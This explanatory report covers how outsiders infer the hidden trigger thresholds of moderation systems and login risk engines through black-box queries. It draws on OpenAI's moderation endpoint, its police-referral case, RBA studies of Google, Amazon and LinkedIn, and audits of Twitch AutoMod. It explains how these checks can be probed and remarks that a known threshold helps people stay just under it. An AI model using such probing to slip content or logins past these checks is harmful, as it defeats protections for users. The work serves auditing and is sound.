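# Inferring the hidden trigger thresholds of a hosted AI moderation system from its outputs

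## What a moderation system decides and what an outsider can see

A hosted moderation system is software on a provider's servers that evaluates content, usually text or images, and returns a result or takes an action. Social networks, review sites and makers of chatbots use such systems because people write far more than human moderators could read. Some providers offer their systems to other companies, and some apply them to their own users. The provider must decide how bad content has to look before it triggers a response, and often doesn't disclose that threshold.

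An outsider can learn something about a moderation system's hidden thresholds by sending it inputs and observing its outputs. An input sent to a system whose workings are hidden is called a black-box query. Security researchers have used such queries to study risk-based authentication (RBA), a login check that asks for extra proof only when a login looks unusual, and auditors have used them on moderation systems. How much the queries reveal depends a good deal on what happens between the input and the action, and on how much of that the sender can see.

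### From message to action

Suppose one friend writes to another: "Late again and I'll strangle you." A classifier, which is a model trained on labelled examples, reads the message and gives it a score in each of several categories of harm. A higher score means that the classifier judges a violation more likely. The system then compares each score with a trigger threshold, the point at which it acts. (A trigger threshold can also be a count or a level, such as a third violation within a month.) Where the score reaches the threshold, the system raises a flag, a yes-or-no result. With invented numbers:

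| Category | Score | Threshold | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.41 | 0.50 | no |
| Threats | 0.56 | 0.60 | no |
| Violence | 0.62 | 0.55 | yes |

Next, the system combines the results. The simplest way is to flag the whole message if any category is flagged, so the violence flag alone is enough to flag this message. If s_c(x) is the score of input x in category c, and t_c is the threshold for that category, the system flags x when s_c(x) ≥ t_c for at least one c. The site then hides the message, passes it to a human reviewer, or just logs it.

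Real systems can be much more complicated than this. A provider might tolerate a higher violence score between accounts that have exchanged messages for years. That would be an interaction, meaning that the effect of one signal depends on the value of another. The provider might also run an extra check only on accounts less than a day old. That would be a branch, a part of the procedure that runs only when a certain condition holds. A system that stores earlier flags and uses them in later decisions is stateful, meaning that its output depends on earlier events as well as the current input. The decision rule is the whole procedure that turns inputs and any stored history into an action. The decision boundary separates inputs that trigger an action from inputs that do not.

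A provider choosing a threshold has to trade missed violations against false alarms, because jokes and real threats often get similar scores. If a score s is an accurate probability that a message is a violation, flagging the message is worthwhile when s × M is at least (1 − s) × F, where M is the harm of missing a violation and F is the harm of a false alarm. This gives a threshold of F/(F + M), so a provider that thinks a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm should flag messages that score 0.25 or higher. Knowing the threshold would therefore tell an outsider something about the provider's priorities. It would also help people who want to stay just below it, which is one reason a provider might not publish it.

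### What the caller gets back

The caller may receive scores and flags, flags only, a visible action only, or nothing at all.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free service that developers call from their own software, returns both scores and flags. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, describes four fields in each result. The `category_scores` field holds a number from 0 to 1 for each of 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm and graphic violence. The `categories` field holds a yes-or-no flag for each category, and `flagged` holds a single overall flag. The `category_applied_input_types` field shows whether each score applies to the text, the image or both. OpenAI's technical reference for the endpoint, *Moderations*, defines `flagged` as true when any category is flagged, which is the same rule as in the example above.

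The field for input types affects how to read a score of zero. Seven of the 13 categories work on text only, and according to the guide, an image sent without text scores 0 in all seven. Such a zero means that the model did not assess the category, so it is not evidence that the image is harmless.

The guide shows a full result for one frame of a war film. The frame was flagged for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), the post that launched the current model family, describes the scores as calibrated, meaning that they should match the probability of a violation. If so, about 38 in 100 inputs that score 0.38 for graphic violence violate that policy.

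The guide, the technical reference and the launch post do not give the cut-offs OpenAI uses to flag content, and neither does its data sheet, *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026). The data sheet does report the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, which ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. But this measure summarises how well the scores separate violations from other content across all possible thresholds, so it does not show which threshold OpenAI chose.

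In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user described an image that the endpoint had flagged for violence at a score of only 0.35. Another user replied that the cut-offs are unpublished, are not 0.50, and are probably tuned by hand for each category. Neither user speaks for OpenAI, and the claim about hand tuning is a guess. Still, the reported score suggests that the categories don't all share one cut-off, because the war-film frame scored 0.38 for graphic violence and was not flagged. If the same version of the model produced both results, and if each flag depends only on its own score, then the cut-off for violence is at most 0.35 and the one for graphic violence is above 0.37. The 0.35 score comes from one user's account of one image.

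The provider sets these cut-offs, but customers can ignore them and set their own. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. When a developer requests moderation alongside a chatbot's reply, the model writes the reply whatever the flags turn out to be. Even a refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content.

Customers can use other companies' software to apply their own thresholds to the scores. API7's *OpenAI Moderation Guardrails*, documentation for a gateway that sits between applications and AI models, explains how to set a threshold for each category. The gateway blocks any input that reaches the customer's threshold, even if OpenAI's overall flag is false, and ignores categories that the customer has not listed. A customer who set a threshold of 0.3 for graphic violence would block the war-film frame under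 that category, even though OpenAI does not flag it there. The tool in Mozilla.ai's *OpenAI moderation* rejects content if OpenAI flags it or if the highest score passes the customer's threshold, so the customer can make the filter stricter than OpenAI's hidden cut-offs but not looser.

A customer knows the thresholds it set itself but not the provider's. The customer's own users may see neither. If the application passes on only the overall flag, users can tell that a message failed, but not by how much or in which category.

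When only the action is visible, the outsider can't see the flag either and has to infer the trigger from an error message or a lost account. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes this kind of process for companies that send requests to its GPT-5 model. OpenAI sorts the requests by risk. If a company repeatedly reaches high levels, it gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue past a time limit, "usually seven days", it loses access to the model. This process has at least three thresholds (a level of risk, a number of repeats and a length of time), and OpenAI gives a figure only for the time. The company can't tell from a warning email alone which requests counted towards it.

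OpenAI can also block a single person. Its *Safety checks* says that after a high-confidence violation, OpenAI blocks the identifier a company has attached to that user, and all later GPT-5 requests under it return an error. For its cybersecurity models, OpenAI refers to suspicious activity that "exceeds defined thresholds" without defining them, and returns an error code when it withdraws access. ChatGPT users may see a safety message or a block, and OpenAI notes that a complaint about one response does not immediately remove checks on the account. In all these cases, an innocent input may return an error because of something sent days earlier, so an observer who treats each error as a judgment on the latest message will infer the wrong rule.

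### Triggers with no visible result

Some moderation decisions are invisible to the user. A system can queue an account for human review, and the reviewer can close the case, without the user knowing. The user may also be unaware of a report to the police.

The best-documented example involves a shooter who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had detected and banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police (*OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed to CP24 that staff had considered referring the account to the police and decided against it (*ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, 2026). The police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s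 ChatGPT*, 2026).

OpenAI described the decision most fully in a letter from its head of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account. Human reviewers then considered whether it had broken the usage policy and whether to refer it to the police. They found a violation, and OpenAI banned the account, but they did not find "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for referral. The account holder could have noticed the ban, but the automated detection, the review and the decision not to call the police were not visible outside the company.

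The threshold for referral was also a rule stated in words and applied by people, rather than a score such as 0.55, and its reported wording varies. The Standard quoted OpenAI as requiring a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others", while O'Leary has "and" in place of "or". A credible plan for next year would meet the threshold with "or" but not with "and". The difference may be only loose drafting, but an outsider with only the company's statements cannot tell.

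O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, since a user planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing. She said it would refer the same account under the new criteria, a different outcome due entirely to the rule change because the facts were the same. She also promised periodic reviews of the separate thresholds that automated detection systems apply earlier in the process. An account that never reaches those thresholds gets no human review by that route. If no report to the police follows, an outsider cannot know whether the software didn't flag the account or a reviewer read the conversations and closed the case.

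OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes more of the process. The automated stage uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and matching against digital fingerprints of known material. Trained staff then read flagged activity in context, including patterns of behaviour over time. They can dismiss a case, act on it or escalate it, and a small number of escalated cases get a deeper investigation that uses "structured criteria" to assess the level of risk. OpenAI publishes neither those criteria nor any number for the automated stage.

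Referral totals are little help in inferring the threshold. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, but it gave no figure for earlier quarters and did not say how many conversations the referrals were drawn from, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). A strict threshold applied to many alarming conversations could produce the same total as a loose one applied to few. Individual referrals occasionally become public when the police act. Rijo describes a man in Brazil who was arrested after OpenAI sent a report to the FBI; his lawyer denies his guilt. Such cases show only accounts that met the threshold, because an account that fell just short normally leaves no public record. Tumbler Ridge is an exception that became known because of the shooting that followed. British Columbia has since sued OpenAI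 in California over the lack of a warning, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026); its claims are allegations so far.

### What "recovering the threshold" can mean

People who claim to have recovered a hidden threshold may mean quite different things, and evidence for one kind of claim can be useless for another.

In the narrowest sense, inferring a threshold means finding its numerical value, such as 0.55 for violence. This makes sense when the caller sees scores, because the threshold must lie above the highest unflagged score and no higher than the lowest flagged one. When the caller sees only flags, the scale is hidden. If the system squared every score and changed the violence threshold from 0.55 to 0.3025, every decision would stay the same. No number of black-box queries could distinguish the two systems, so the caller can't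 recover the threshold's value from flags alone. Counts and time limits don't have this problem, because an outsider can count messages and days without the provider's help.

Finding the threshold is also of limited use. Someone who knows that it is 0.55 still cannot predict what will happen to a new message without its score, which comes from the provider's classifier.

A second aim is to predict the system's decisions on a specific kind of input, such as restaurant reviews in English. This doesn't require access to the scores, and a good prediction may be all that an auditor or customer wants. A claim of success has to specify the kind of input, because accurate predictions on English restaurant reviews are no evidence of accuracy on photographs or on reviews in Thai. It also has to include a sensible baseline and count errors on flagged and unflagged inputs separately. If a system flags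 30 of 1,000 reviews, for example, always predicting "no flag" is right 97% of the time but reveals nothing about the threshold.

The most ambitious aim is to reconstruct the whole decision rule, including every branch and interaction, any state the system stores, and the steps that people carry out. An outsider who succeeded could predict the system's decision for any input and history. But two rules can agree on every query sent so far and still differ on untested cases, such as accounts less than a day old.

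All three kinds of result can also go out of date. OpenAI warns customers that policies based on its scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model, and it changed its referral criteria within months.

How much of the decision rule is hidden from outsiders varies a lot between systems. OpenAI documents the moderation endpoint's categories and how the flags combine, but outsiders can't see the classifier or its roughly 13 cut-offs. For police referrals, part of the rule is the judgement of reviewers and outside experts on difficult cases, and that part may not be written down even inside the company.

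## What testers of login risk engines found

A login risk engine works much like a hosted moderation system. It computes a score from inputs and takes an action when the score crosses a trigger threshold. It is easier to test from outside in one respect, because a tester can change only the browser language or the city of the login, whereas changing one word of a threat may change its whole meaning. Several research teams have used such isolated changes to study the login checks of companies such as Google and Amazon, which do not publish their rules.

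### From signals to a risk score

When someone enters a password, the service also receives their IP address, a number that identifies the internet connection and gives a rough location, and their user agent, a line of text that names the browser and operating system. It can also get the browser's language, the screen resolution and the time.

RBA compares these signals with a record of the user's earlier logins and calculates a risk score, which services typically sort into low, medium and high. At low risk, the user gets in with the password alone. At medium risk, the service may ask for a code sent by email or text, set a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop software), or email a warning. At high risk, it can refuse the login, but services rarely do because this would lock out genuine users whom the engine has misjudged.

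Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, set out one way of calculating the score, which Freeman and colleagues had published in 2016. For a user u whose login has the feature values v₁ to v_d, the score is

S = [p(v₁)/p(v₁|u) × … × p(v_d)/p(v_d|u)] × p(u|attack)/p(u|legit)

Here p(v) is the share of all logins at the service that have the value v, and p(v|u) is the share of this user's past logins that have it. The last factor compares how likely attackers are to target the user with how often the user logs in, and it equals 1 for a user who is average on both. A value raises the score when it is common in general but rare for this user.

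In an example with invented numbers, a user has logged in 20 times, 19 with Safari and one with Chrome. Eighteen of those logins came from Oslo and two from Bergen. Across the service, 19% of logins use Safari and 60% use Chrome, while 30% come from Oslo and 20% from Bergen.

| Login | Browser factor | City factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safari, Oslo | 0.19/0.95 = 0.2 | 0.30/0.90 = 0.33 | 0.07 |
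| Safari, Bergen | 0.2 | 0.20/0.10 = 2 | 0.4 |
| Chrome, Oslo | 0.60/0.05 = 12 | 0.33 | 4 |
| Chrome, Bergen | 12 | 2 | 24 |

If the engine requires extra proof at a score of 10, only the last login triggers a request. A tester who changed the browser and the city one at a time would see no request either time, and might wrongly conclude that neither affects the score.

### The gap between Frankfurt and Paris

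Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth (2019), in *Is This Really You?*, tested eight services: Amazon, Facebook, GOG.com (a games shop), Google, iCloud, LinkedIn, Steam and Twitch. They invented 28 people and opened 224 accounts for them, of which 204 were still available when the tests began. Over 3.5 months, from December 2017 to March 2018, they completed 20 sessions of ordinary use for each invented person from a fixed IP address in Cologne, to give every service a record of normal behaviour. They wanted many accounts because each login adds to an account's record, so a second test on the same account may not give the same result as a test on a fresh one.

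The testers' first study changed only the IP address. It used seven settings, starting with the user's usual address as a baseline and ending with Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

| Login from | Google | Amazon and LinkedIn | GOG.com | Facebook, Steam, Twitch and iCloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual address, Cologne | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| New address, same building | nothing | nothing | extra proof | nothing |
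| Another provider, Cologne | email alert | nothing | extra proof | nothing |
| Frankfurt | email alert | nothing | extra proof | nothing |
| Paris | extra proof | extra proof | extra proof | nothing |
| Oregon | extra proof | extra proof | extra proof | nothing |
| Tor | extra proof | extra proof | extra proof | no extra proof |

Steam showed the Tor user a CAPTCHA before login, and Twitch didn't show its usual CAPTCHA to the user on the second provider in Cologne. The researchers took these as signs that the services keep lists of distrusted and trusted addresses, not as signs of risk-based authentication (RBA).

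The researchers defined a service's threshold for the IP address as the point at which it first asked for extra proof. For Google, Amazon and LinkedIn, that point was Paris. These services had accepted a login from Frankfurt without extra proof. The test only showed that each engine's trigger lay above the score it gave the Frankfurt login and no higher than the score it gave the Paris one, and the researchers couldn't see either score.

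They also could not tell whether Paris mattered because of its distance or because it is in another country. Paris is about 400 km from Cologne, while Frankfurt is about 150 km away and in Germany. Engines that trigger at 200 km, at 350 km and at the German border would all have produced the same column in the table.

Each setting also used a different account, usually only one, so an oddity in a single account could have looked like an effect of location. This is unlikely to explain the results across the three services, because all of them asked for proof at logins from Paris, Oregon and Tor but not from anywhere nearer.

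The gap at GOG.com was much narrower, because a new IP address in the same building was enough to trigger a request for extra proof. The researchers assumed that GOG.com only checked whether the exact address was in a list of the user's past ones. This is probably the closest any of these studies came to recovering a rule, and it helped that the rule was so simple. Google's email alerts also revealed a second threshold, lower than the one for extra proof. It fell between a new address at the same university and an address from a different provider in the same city.

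### Testing all 31 combinations

In the second study, the researchers tested which of five signals the engines used: IP address, user agent, language, time (time zone and hour of login) and screen resolution. Each signal could be normal or changed, and they tested all 31 combinations (2⁵ − 1) with at least one change.

For the changed IP address, the testers used the most distant location that had not yet led to a request for proof. This was Frankfurt for Google, Amazon and LinkedIn, and Oregon for the four services that had not reacted. They wanted to start just under the threshold, where a small push from another signal would be visible. At GOG.com only the usual address qualified, so the address there stayed the same. They made the other four changes large. They had always used Chrome on Linux, set to German and Berlin time. They switched to Firefox on Windows, set to Mexican Spanish and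 Mexican time, and logged in just after midnight in Cologne.

LinkedIn gave the clearest result. It asked for extra proof whenever the Frankfurt IP address was combined with any other change. Without the new address, the other changes had no visible effect. The researchers concluded that LinkedIn used all five signals and gave the IP address the most weight.

An engine's visible reactions don't show exactly how much weight it gives each feature. Suppose an engine adds up points and asks for proof at 10. It could give 8 points for the Frankfurt address and 2 for each other change. Or it could give 9 for Frankfurt, 1 for the browser, 1 for the language, 3 for the time and 4 for the resolution. Both engines ask for proof whenever Frankfurt comes with any other change, and neither asks without it. An engine with no points, only a rule about an unfamiliar address plus anything else unfamiliar,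 would behave the same way. Wiefling and colleagues wrote that they had only visible reactions to go on, so "we can only estimate internal weightings for features".

Google sent an email alert when the researchers changed just the IP address, the user agent or the resolution, but not when they changed the language, the time or both. When they changed the IP address, the user agent and the time together, Google asked for extra proof. They concluded that Google used the time but gave it less weight than the IP address. They would have missed this if they had tested only one signal at a time.

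Amazon and GOG.com reacted only to the IP address. The Amazon result is fairly strong because the Frankfurt address should have put the score near the threshold, and four large changes still did not push it over. But the result applies only to the five signals tested. The researchers left out some that identify a device more precisely, such as small differences in how a browser draws an image.

Facebook behaved differently from the other services. The researchers could not get it to ask for extra proof on accounts with at least 50 friends. It did ask on two accounts with between 40 and 50 friends and many incoming messages and friend requests, when the researchers changed at least the IP address, user agent and resolution. They explained this by proposing that Facebook protected only some users, an arrangement they called the VIP model. Two accounts are weak evidence for that explanation.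 The team had opened only 14 Facebook accounts, and Facebook suspended six of them during the training period for "suspicious" activity. The researchers declined to say exactly which signals Facebook used.

A third study found that all five services that reacted could ask for a code, and Google sometimes asked which city the user normally signs in from. Facebook's code request displayed the account's full phone number to anyone who reached it. The researchers reported this on 4 September 2018, and Facebook fixed it two days later.

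### What silence can mean

Steam, Twitch and iCloud never required extra proof of identity, even for logins from Oregon with every other tested signal changed. Wiefling and colleagues offered three explanations. The services might not use risk-based authentication, or the test accounts' behaviour might not have triggered it. The services might rely on signals other than the five tested. Or the logins might have alerted staff without showing the user anything.

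The last possibility is much like the unseen human review behind OpenAI's police referrals. In all three cases the tester sees only a successful login, so repeating the same test would not help tell them apart.

Gavazzi, Williams and colleagues (2023) ran into the same problem on a larger scale in *A Study of Multi-Factor and Risk-Based Authentication Availability*. They wanted to know only whether a site used risk-based authentication, so they made their test login look as suspicious as they could. For most of their 208 popular sites, they logged in ten times from Boston, then tried from Bulgaria with a different browser, operating system and screen size. Two months later they tried again from New Zealand. On that attempt, 46 sites refused the login or asked for more proof, 23 allowed it but emailed a warning, and 139 did nothing visible.

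The researchers counted the 139 sites as not using RBA, but noted that a study like theirs can "never prove the absence of RBA". To check, they wrote to all 162 sites that had not blocked the login. None of the 25 that replied disputed the finding. This gives the finding some support, but the other 137 sites did not reply, and a company with a secret check might prefer not to mention it.

Thirteen sites reacted differently to the second login attempt than to the first, and twelve of them were stricter the second time. Gavazzi and colleagues gave four possible reasons. The sites might protect only accounts that have reached a certain age, the first attempt might have made them treat later ones more strictly, they might have rated a login from New Zealand as riskier than one from Bulgaria, or they might have changed their rules between attempts. The team would have needed new accounts on every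 site and many more months to test these explanations separately.

The testers found some evidence that a long, realistic account history matters less than one might expect. On 50 sites, they compared an account with ten quick logins in a row to one with a week of normal use, and both got the same response every time. Facebook's treatment of the 2019 accounts suggests there are exceptions.

### Google, Amazon and Facebook again

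Makowski and Pöhn (2023), in *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited*, retested Google, Amazon and Facebook, mostly in November and December 2022, to see whether the 2019 results still held. They used 14 account set-ups (five at Google, three at Amazon and six at Facebook) and 22 test cases, of which ten concerned location, nine the device and three the phone's SIM card. Unlike the 2019 team, which had tried to make its accounts alike, they deliberately varied theirs to see whether the account itself affected the response.

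Google's risk engine seems to have used something fixed when an account was opened, which a tester who looked only at the login would miss. The researchers opened two accounts on a desktop computer, where Google required a phone number, and three on an Android phone, where it didn't. When they logged in over public Wi-Fi in an unfamiliar place, Google asked for extra proof only on the desktop accounts. Adding a phone number to an Android account later made no difference. These tests can't identify what the engine used, because opening an account on a desktop and having to give a number always went together.

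In the travel tests, the researchers logged in from a neighbouring country and from another continent, sometimes straight after a login at home and sometimes after enough time for a real journey. Surprisingly, the possible journeys triggered a check on most accounts, while the impossible ones triggered a check only on the desktop accounts. The first test to get a response from all five was a possible journey to another continent after two days without any login, so the pause may have mattered as much as the distance.

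Most of the device tests had no effect at Google. The exceptions were forced password resets, which came earlier on the desktop accounts. Makowski and Pöhn could not tell whether Google was reacting to the login itself or to the run of quick logins before it. Removing the SIM card made no difference, but inserting one from another phone company did. The researchers then could not log in at all to the one account with no recovery details. In the earlier location tests, Google had let them into the same account after they gave a phone number unconnected to it.

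Amazon's checks were mild and inconsistent. Amazon asked the user to retype the password and solve a CAPTCHA, sometimes on one account but not another in the same test. Solving one CAPTCHA seemed to prevent the next few. If so, the result of any single test depended on how recently the tester had last solved a CAPTCHA. An unusual time zone also triggered the CAPTCHA, although in 2019 no signal other than the IP address had affected Amazon's checks. None of the SIM tests produced a response from Amazon.

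Facebook either accepted or rejected each login, and never asked for further proof of identity. When it rejected a login, it said that the login details were wrong, so a user could not tell a risk check from a typing mistake. It rejected half the accounts when they logged in from a neighbouring country, including both busy and idle profiles. Facebook later blocked two accounts, one of them the busiest, and they missed the device tests. None of the device or SIM tests triggered anything on the remaining accounts.

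Facebook had already blocked several accounts soon after the researchers opened them in quick succession. The researchers suspected that it had linked their accounts and flagged them all before the tests began. If so, the later blocks are better evidence of how Facebook detects fake accounts than of how it assesses logins.

Makowski and Pöhn described the 2019 work as partly verified. Large changes of location still triggered Google's check, and all three services still allowed many unusual logins without a warning or extra check. But Google asked for extra proof in situations where the 2019 team had received only an email, and the responses varied enough to suggest more than three levels of risk.

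The testers did not find the VIP model, and thought that three months might have been too short. Their accounts also had at most five friends each, while the two accounts that prompted the idea, by setting off Facebook's check in the 2019 study, had 40 to 50. The negative result is therefore weak evidence against the VIP model, but those two accounts are still the only evidence for it.

It is hard to say why the other results differ. The companies may well have changed their engines in the more than four years between the studies, and the accounts were different too. The 2019 team made only one or two test logins per account in its main study, but Makowski and Pöhn made a long series, so earlier tests could have affected later ones.

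### From logins to forgotten passwords

No study published from 2024 to 2026 appears to have repeated either set of threshold tests. The closest is *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* (2024), in which Büttner, Pedersen and colleagues applied the same approach to account recovery, the process for people who have lost their password. They tested Google between October 2021 and March 2022, then Amazon, Dropbox, GOG.com and LinkedIn in early 2023.

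LinkedIn was again the most consistent. On all five accounts, it required a CAPTCHA when the request came through Tor and did not when it came from the usual browser and place. The number of puzzles varied from one to five, so the researchers had something closer to a score than a yes or no. All the accounts normally logged in from Europe. Requests that seemed to come from elsewhere in Europe mostly got one or two puzzles, and those from North America mostly got three or five. Three of the 13 requests broke the pattern, with one puzzle for Mexico, three for the Czech Republic and five for the Netherlands. LinkedIn probably takes location into account, but it is clearly not the only factor.

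Amazon's results were inconsistent. Most accounts got no CAPTCHA, one got it in both the normal and the suspicious setting, and one got it only in the suspicious setting. When the researchers retested an account that had not been given a CAPTCHA, one appeared in both settings. They concluded that Amazon was judging risk by something their two settings did not control. Dropbox and GOG.com responded the same way in both settings.

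At Google, an unfamiliar browser or IP address made account recovery harder, but the process could also change from one day to the next with the same account, recovery options, browser and IP address. One route first led to a reset email after a 48-hour wait, but later ended in failure. Büttner and colleagues took this as a sign that Google used more signals than the two they varied. That may be right, but the same changes would appear if the engine took earlier attempts into account or if Google had adjusted it overnight.

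Other recent work has moved away from thresholds. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to set off warnings at 251 popular websites and collected 161 emails for *Who is Trying to Access My Account?*, a study of how people react to such messages. The warnings explained little. Of those that followed a correct password, only 37% gave a reason for the check and 22% gave the location of the login. The study's table of earlier research lists no repeat of the 2019 tests, but it omits Makowski and Pöhn, so it is incomplete.

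### Working from a service's own records

For the 2022 study that set out the risk formula, Wiefling and colleagues instead ran Freeman's formula themselves, on a year of login records from Telenor, a Norwegian telecoms company. The records covered 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts, of which 12.5 million succeeded. The researchers could see every score, and they knew the weights because they had set them. Within the IP address signal, for example, the exact address had a weight of 0.6, its network 0.3 and its country 0.1.

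They could also choose the threshold and measure its effect. They simulated attackers with different amounts of knowledge, set the threshold to stop a given share of them, and replayed the genuine logins to count how often real users would have had to verify their identity. Stopping 99% of attackers who knew the victim's location, device and browser meant checking the average user at every second login, while stopping 98% meant checking at every fourth. No outsider could make this comparison for Google, because it requires the scores and a very large number of real logins.

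The weights and thresholds belonged to the researchers' own model, so they do not reveal Google's rule. The researchers believed that Google, Amazon and LinkedIn used something similar, but their evidence was the 2019 black-box study.

Two outside testers could report quite different behaviour from the same engine at the same threshold, just because one of them logged in more often. When the threshold was set to stop 99% of the better-informed attackers, people who logged in daily faced a check about every fourth time, while those who logged in weekly or less faced one almost every time.

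A login's score also depends on other users' logins. In the Oslo example, if Chrome's share of all logins rose from 60% to 75%, the score for a Chrome login from Oslo would rise from 4 to 5, even though neither the user nor the service had changed anything. A login already close to the threshold could cross it.

The researchers also tried a simpler model that looks only for exact matches in the user's history, as GOG.com's check appeared to do. In a simulation where the attackers appeared to be in the victim's own country, a tiny change in this model's threshold cut the share of attackers stopped from 96% to 53%. A tester whose suspicious logins all came from abroad could miss such a change.

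## What audits of moderation systems have recovered

Audits of moderation systems have mostly recovered error rates and a rough idea of which words matter. None of the main audits has recovered the value of a threshold on a hidden score. The closest thing to a recovered rule is a long list of phrases that trigger blocking on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app.

Some auditors change one part of an input at a time, as the testers of login engines did when they moved a login from Frankfurt to Paris. But with comments, nobody can say in advance which of two sentences is further from the threshold. So auditors usually start with thousands of comments that people have already labelled as hateful or harmless, and count how often the system's decisions match the labels.

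### How often the filters are wrong

Twitch, a live-streaming site, gives streamers a tool called AutoMod, which holds chat messages for a moderator to review. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent AutoMod more than 107,000 comments from four labelled datasets. They ran the test in December 2024 and January 2025, on streams only they could see. For each message it held, AutoMod reported a category and the offending words, which is more than most systems reveal.

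The researchers modelled AutoMod as a set of filters. Each filter returns 1 if a text violates its criterion, such as misogyny, and 0 if it doesn't. The streamer chooses which filters to turn on, and AutoMod holds a message if at least one active filter returns 1. OpenAI's moderation endpoint combines its flags in the same way. The model has no scores, so any threshold is hidden inside a filter.

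The main test used all four of AutoMod's discrimination filters (disability; misogyny; race, ethnicity and religion; sex, sexuality and gender), set to the strictest level.

| Collection | What it contains | Hateful comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | real social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | comments people wrote to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | machine-written text, mostly without slurs | 7% | 2% |
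| Implicit Hate Corpus | posts from Twitter, mostly without slurs | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

On DynaHate, AutoMod was just as likely to flag a harmless comment as a hateful one, so its flags did not help distinguish between them.

These rates depend on the labels as well as on AutoMod. The researchers counted an SBIC post as hateful only if every annotator had found it offensive. When they included posts on which the annotators disagreed, AutoMod caught an even smaller share. An auditor therefore also has to set a threshold for how much annotator agreement makes a post count as hateful.

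In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five services that other companies use to moderate text: OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, Google's Natural Language API, and Perspective, from Google's sister company Jigsaw. They made about five million queries between March and August 2024, before OpenAI released its current family of moderation models. They used texts from SBIC, ToxiGen, Civil Comments and HateXplain, with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts.

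On SBIC, Google's service missed 22% of the hateful posts and flagged 50% of the harmless ones, while OpenAI's missed 53% and flagged 9%. It is hard to tell from these figures alone whether one classifier is better or Google's just uses a lower threshold.

### Errors that come from the threshold

Hartmann and colleagues could partly separate the two explanations because the services return scores. They compared each service's accuracy, the share of texts it classifies correctly at a given threshold, with its area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well it ranks texts and does not depend on any threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

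Suppose four hateful comments score 0.20, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.60, and four harmless ones score 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The hateful comment has the higher score in 15 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is 0.94. But a threshold of 0.50 catches only one of the hateful comments, and the accuracy is 5 out of 8. Lowering the threshold to 0.28 raises the accuracy to 7 out of 8 without changing the classifier.

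On ToxiGen, Perspective had an AUC of 82.9% but an accuracy of only 61.6%. Calling every text harmless would have scored 50%. Perspective flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts and missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. If the two kinds of error matter equally, the threshold was much too high for this sort of text.

Hartmann and colleagues noted that AUC tended to be higher than accuracy across the services, and suggested that threshold settings may be causing some of the errors. The gap alone is weak evidence for this reasonable inference, because AUC normally exceeds accuracy even at the best possible threshold. If the scores of hateful and harmless texts follow two bell curves of equal width, Perspective's AUC of 82.9% allows an accuracy of about 75%, well above its actual accuracy. On the same assumption, Amazon's AUC of 97.4% on Civil Comments allows about 92%, and its actual accuracy was 92.2%.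 Amazon's threshold was therefore probably about right for that collection, despite the five-point gap between AUC and accuracy.

The provider may not have set the threshold at fault, because most of these services let the customer choose it. The researchers found that only Perspective gave much guidance on how to choose. An auditor who picks a threshold to count errors is partly measuring the effect of that choice. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, used a threshold of 0.5 to test whether four closed classifiers flagged comments about different groups at different rates. When they tried 0.7 instead, they found that the choice of threshold could make a classifier look either fairer or less fair.

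On Twitch, streamers can't see AutoMod's scores, but they can set each filter's strictness from 0 (off) to 4. Shukla and colleagues ran the Implicit Hate Corpus through AutoMod at every setting. It caught 5.31% of the hateful comments at level 1 and 6.42% at level 4. If the levels are successively lower thresholds on one score, only about 1% of these comments scored between the level 1 and level 4 thresholds, and about 94% scored below both.

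Raising AutoMod's filter level blocked more harmless text but hardly any more implicit hate. The researchers picked 20 sensitive phrases and had GPT-4o, a language model, use them in educational or empowering sentences, which Twitch's guidelines allow when the intent is clear. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of these sentences at level 2 and 98.5% at level 4. The same change raised the share flagged in the Implicit Hate Corpus by only 0.1 percentage points.

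### Words that raise the score

Most of the hateful comments that AutoMod missed contained no swear words. To test whether slurs made the difference, Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive SBIC posts that AutoMod had missed and that contained no slurs. They replaced each group's ordinary name with a slur for that group and sent the posts again. Twitch blocked all 110.

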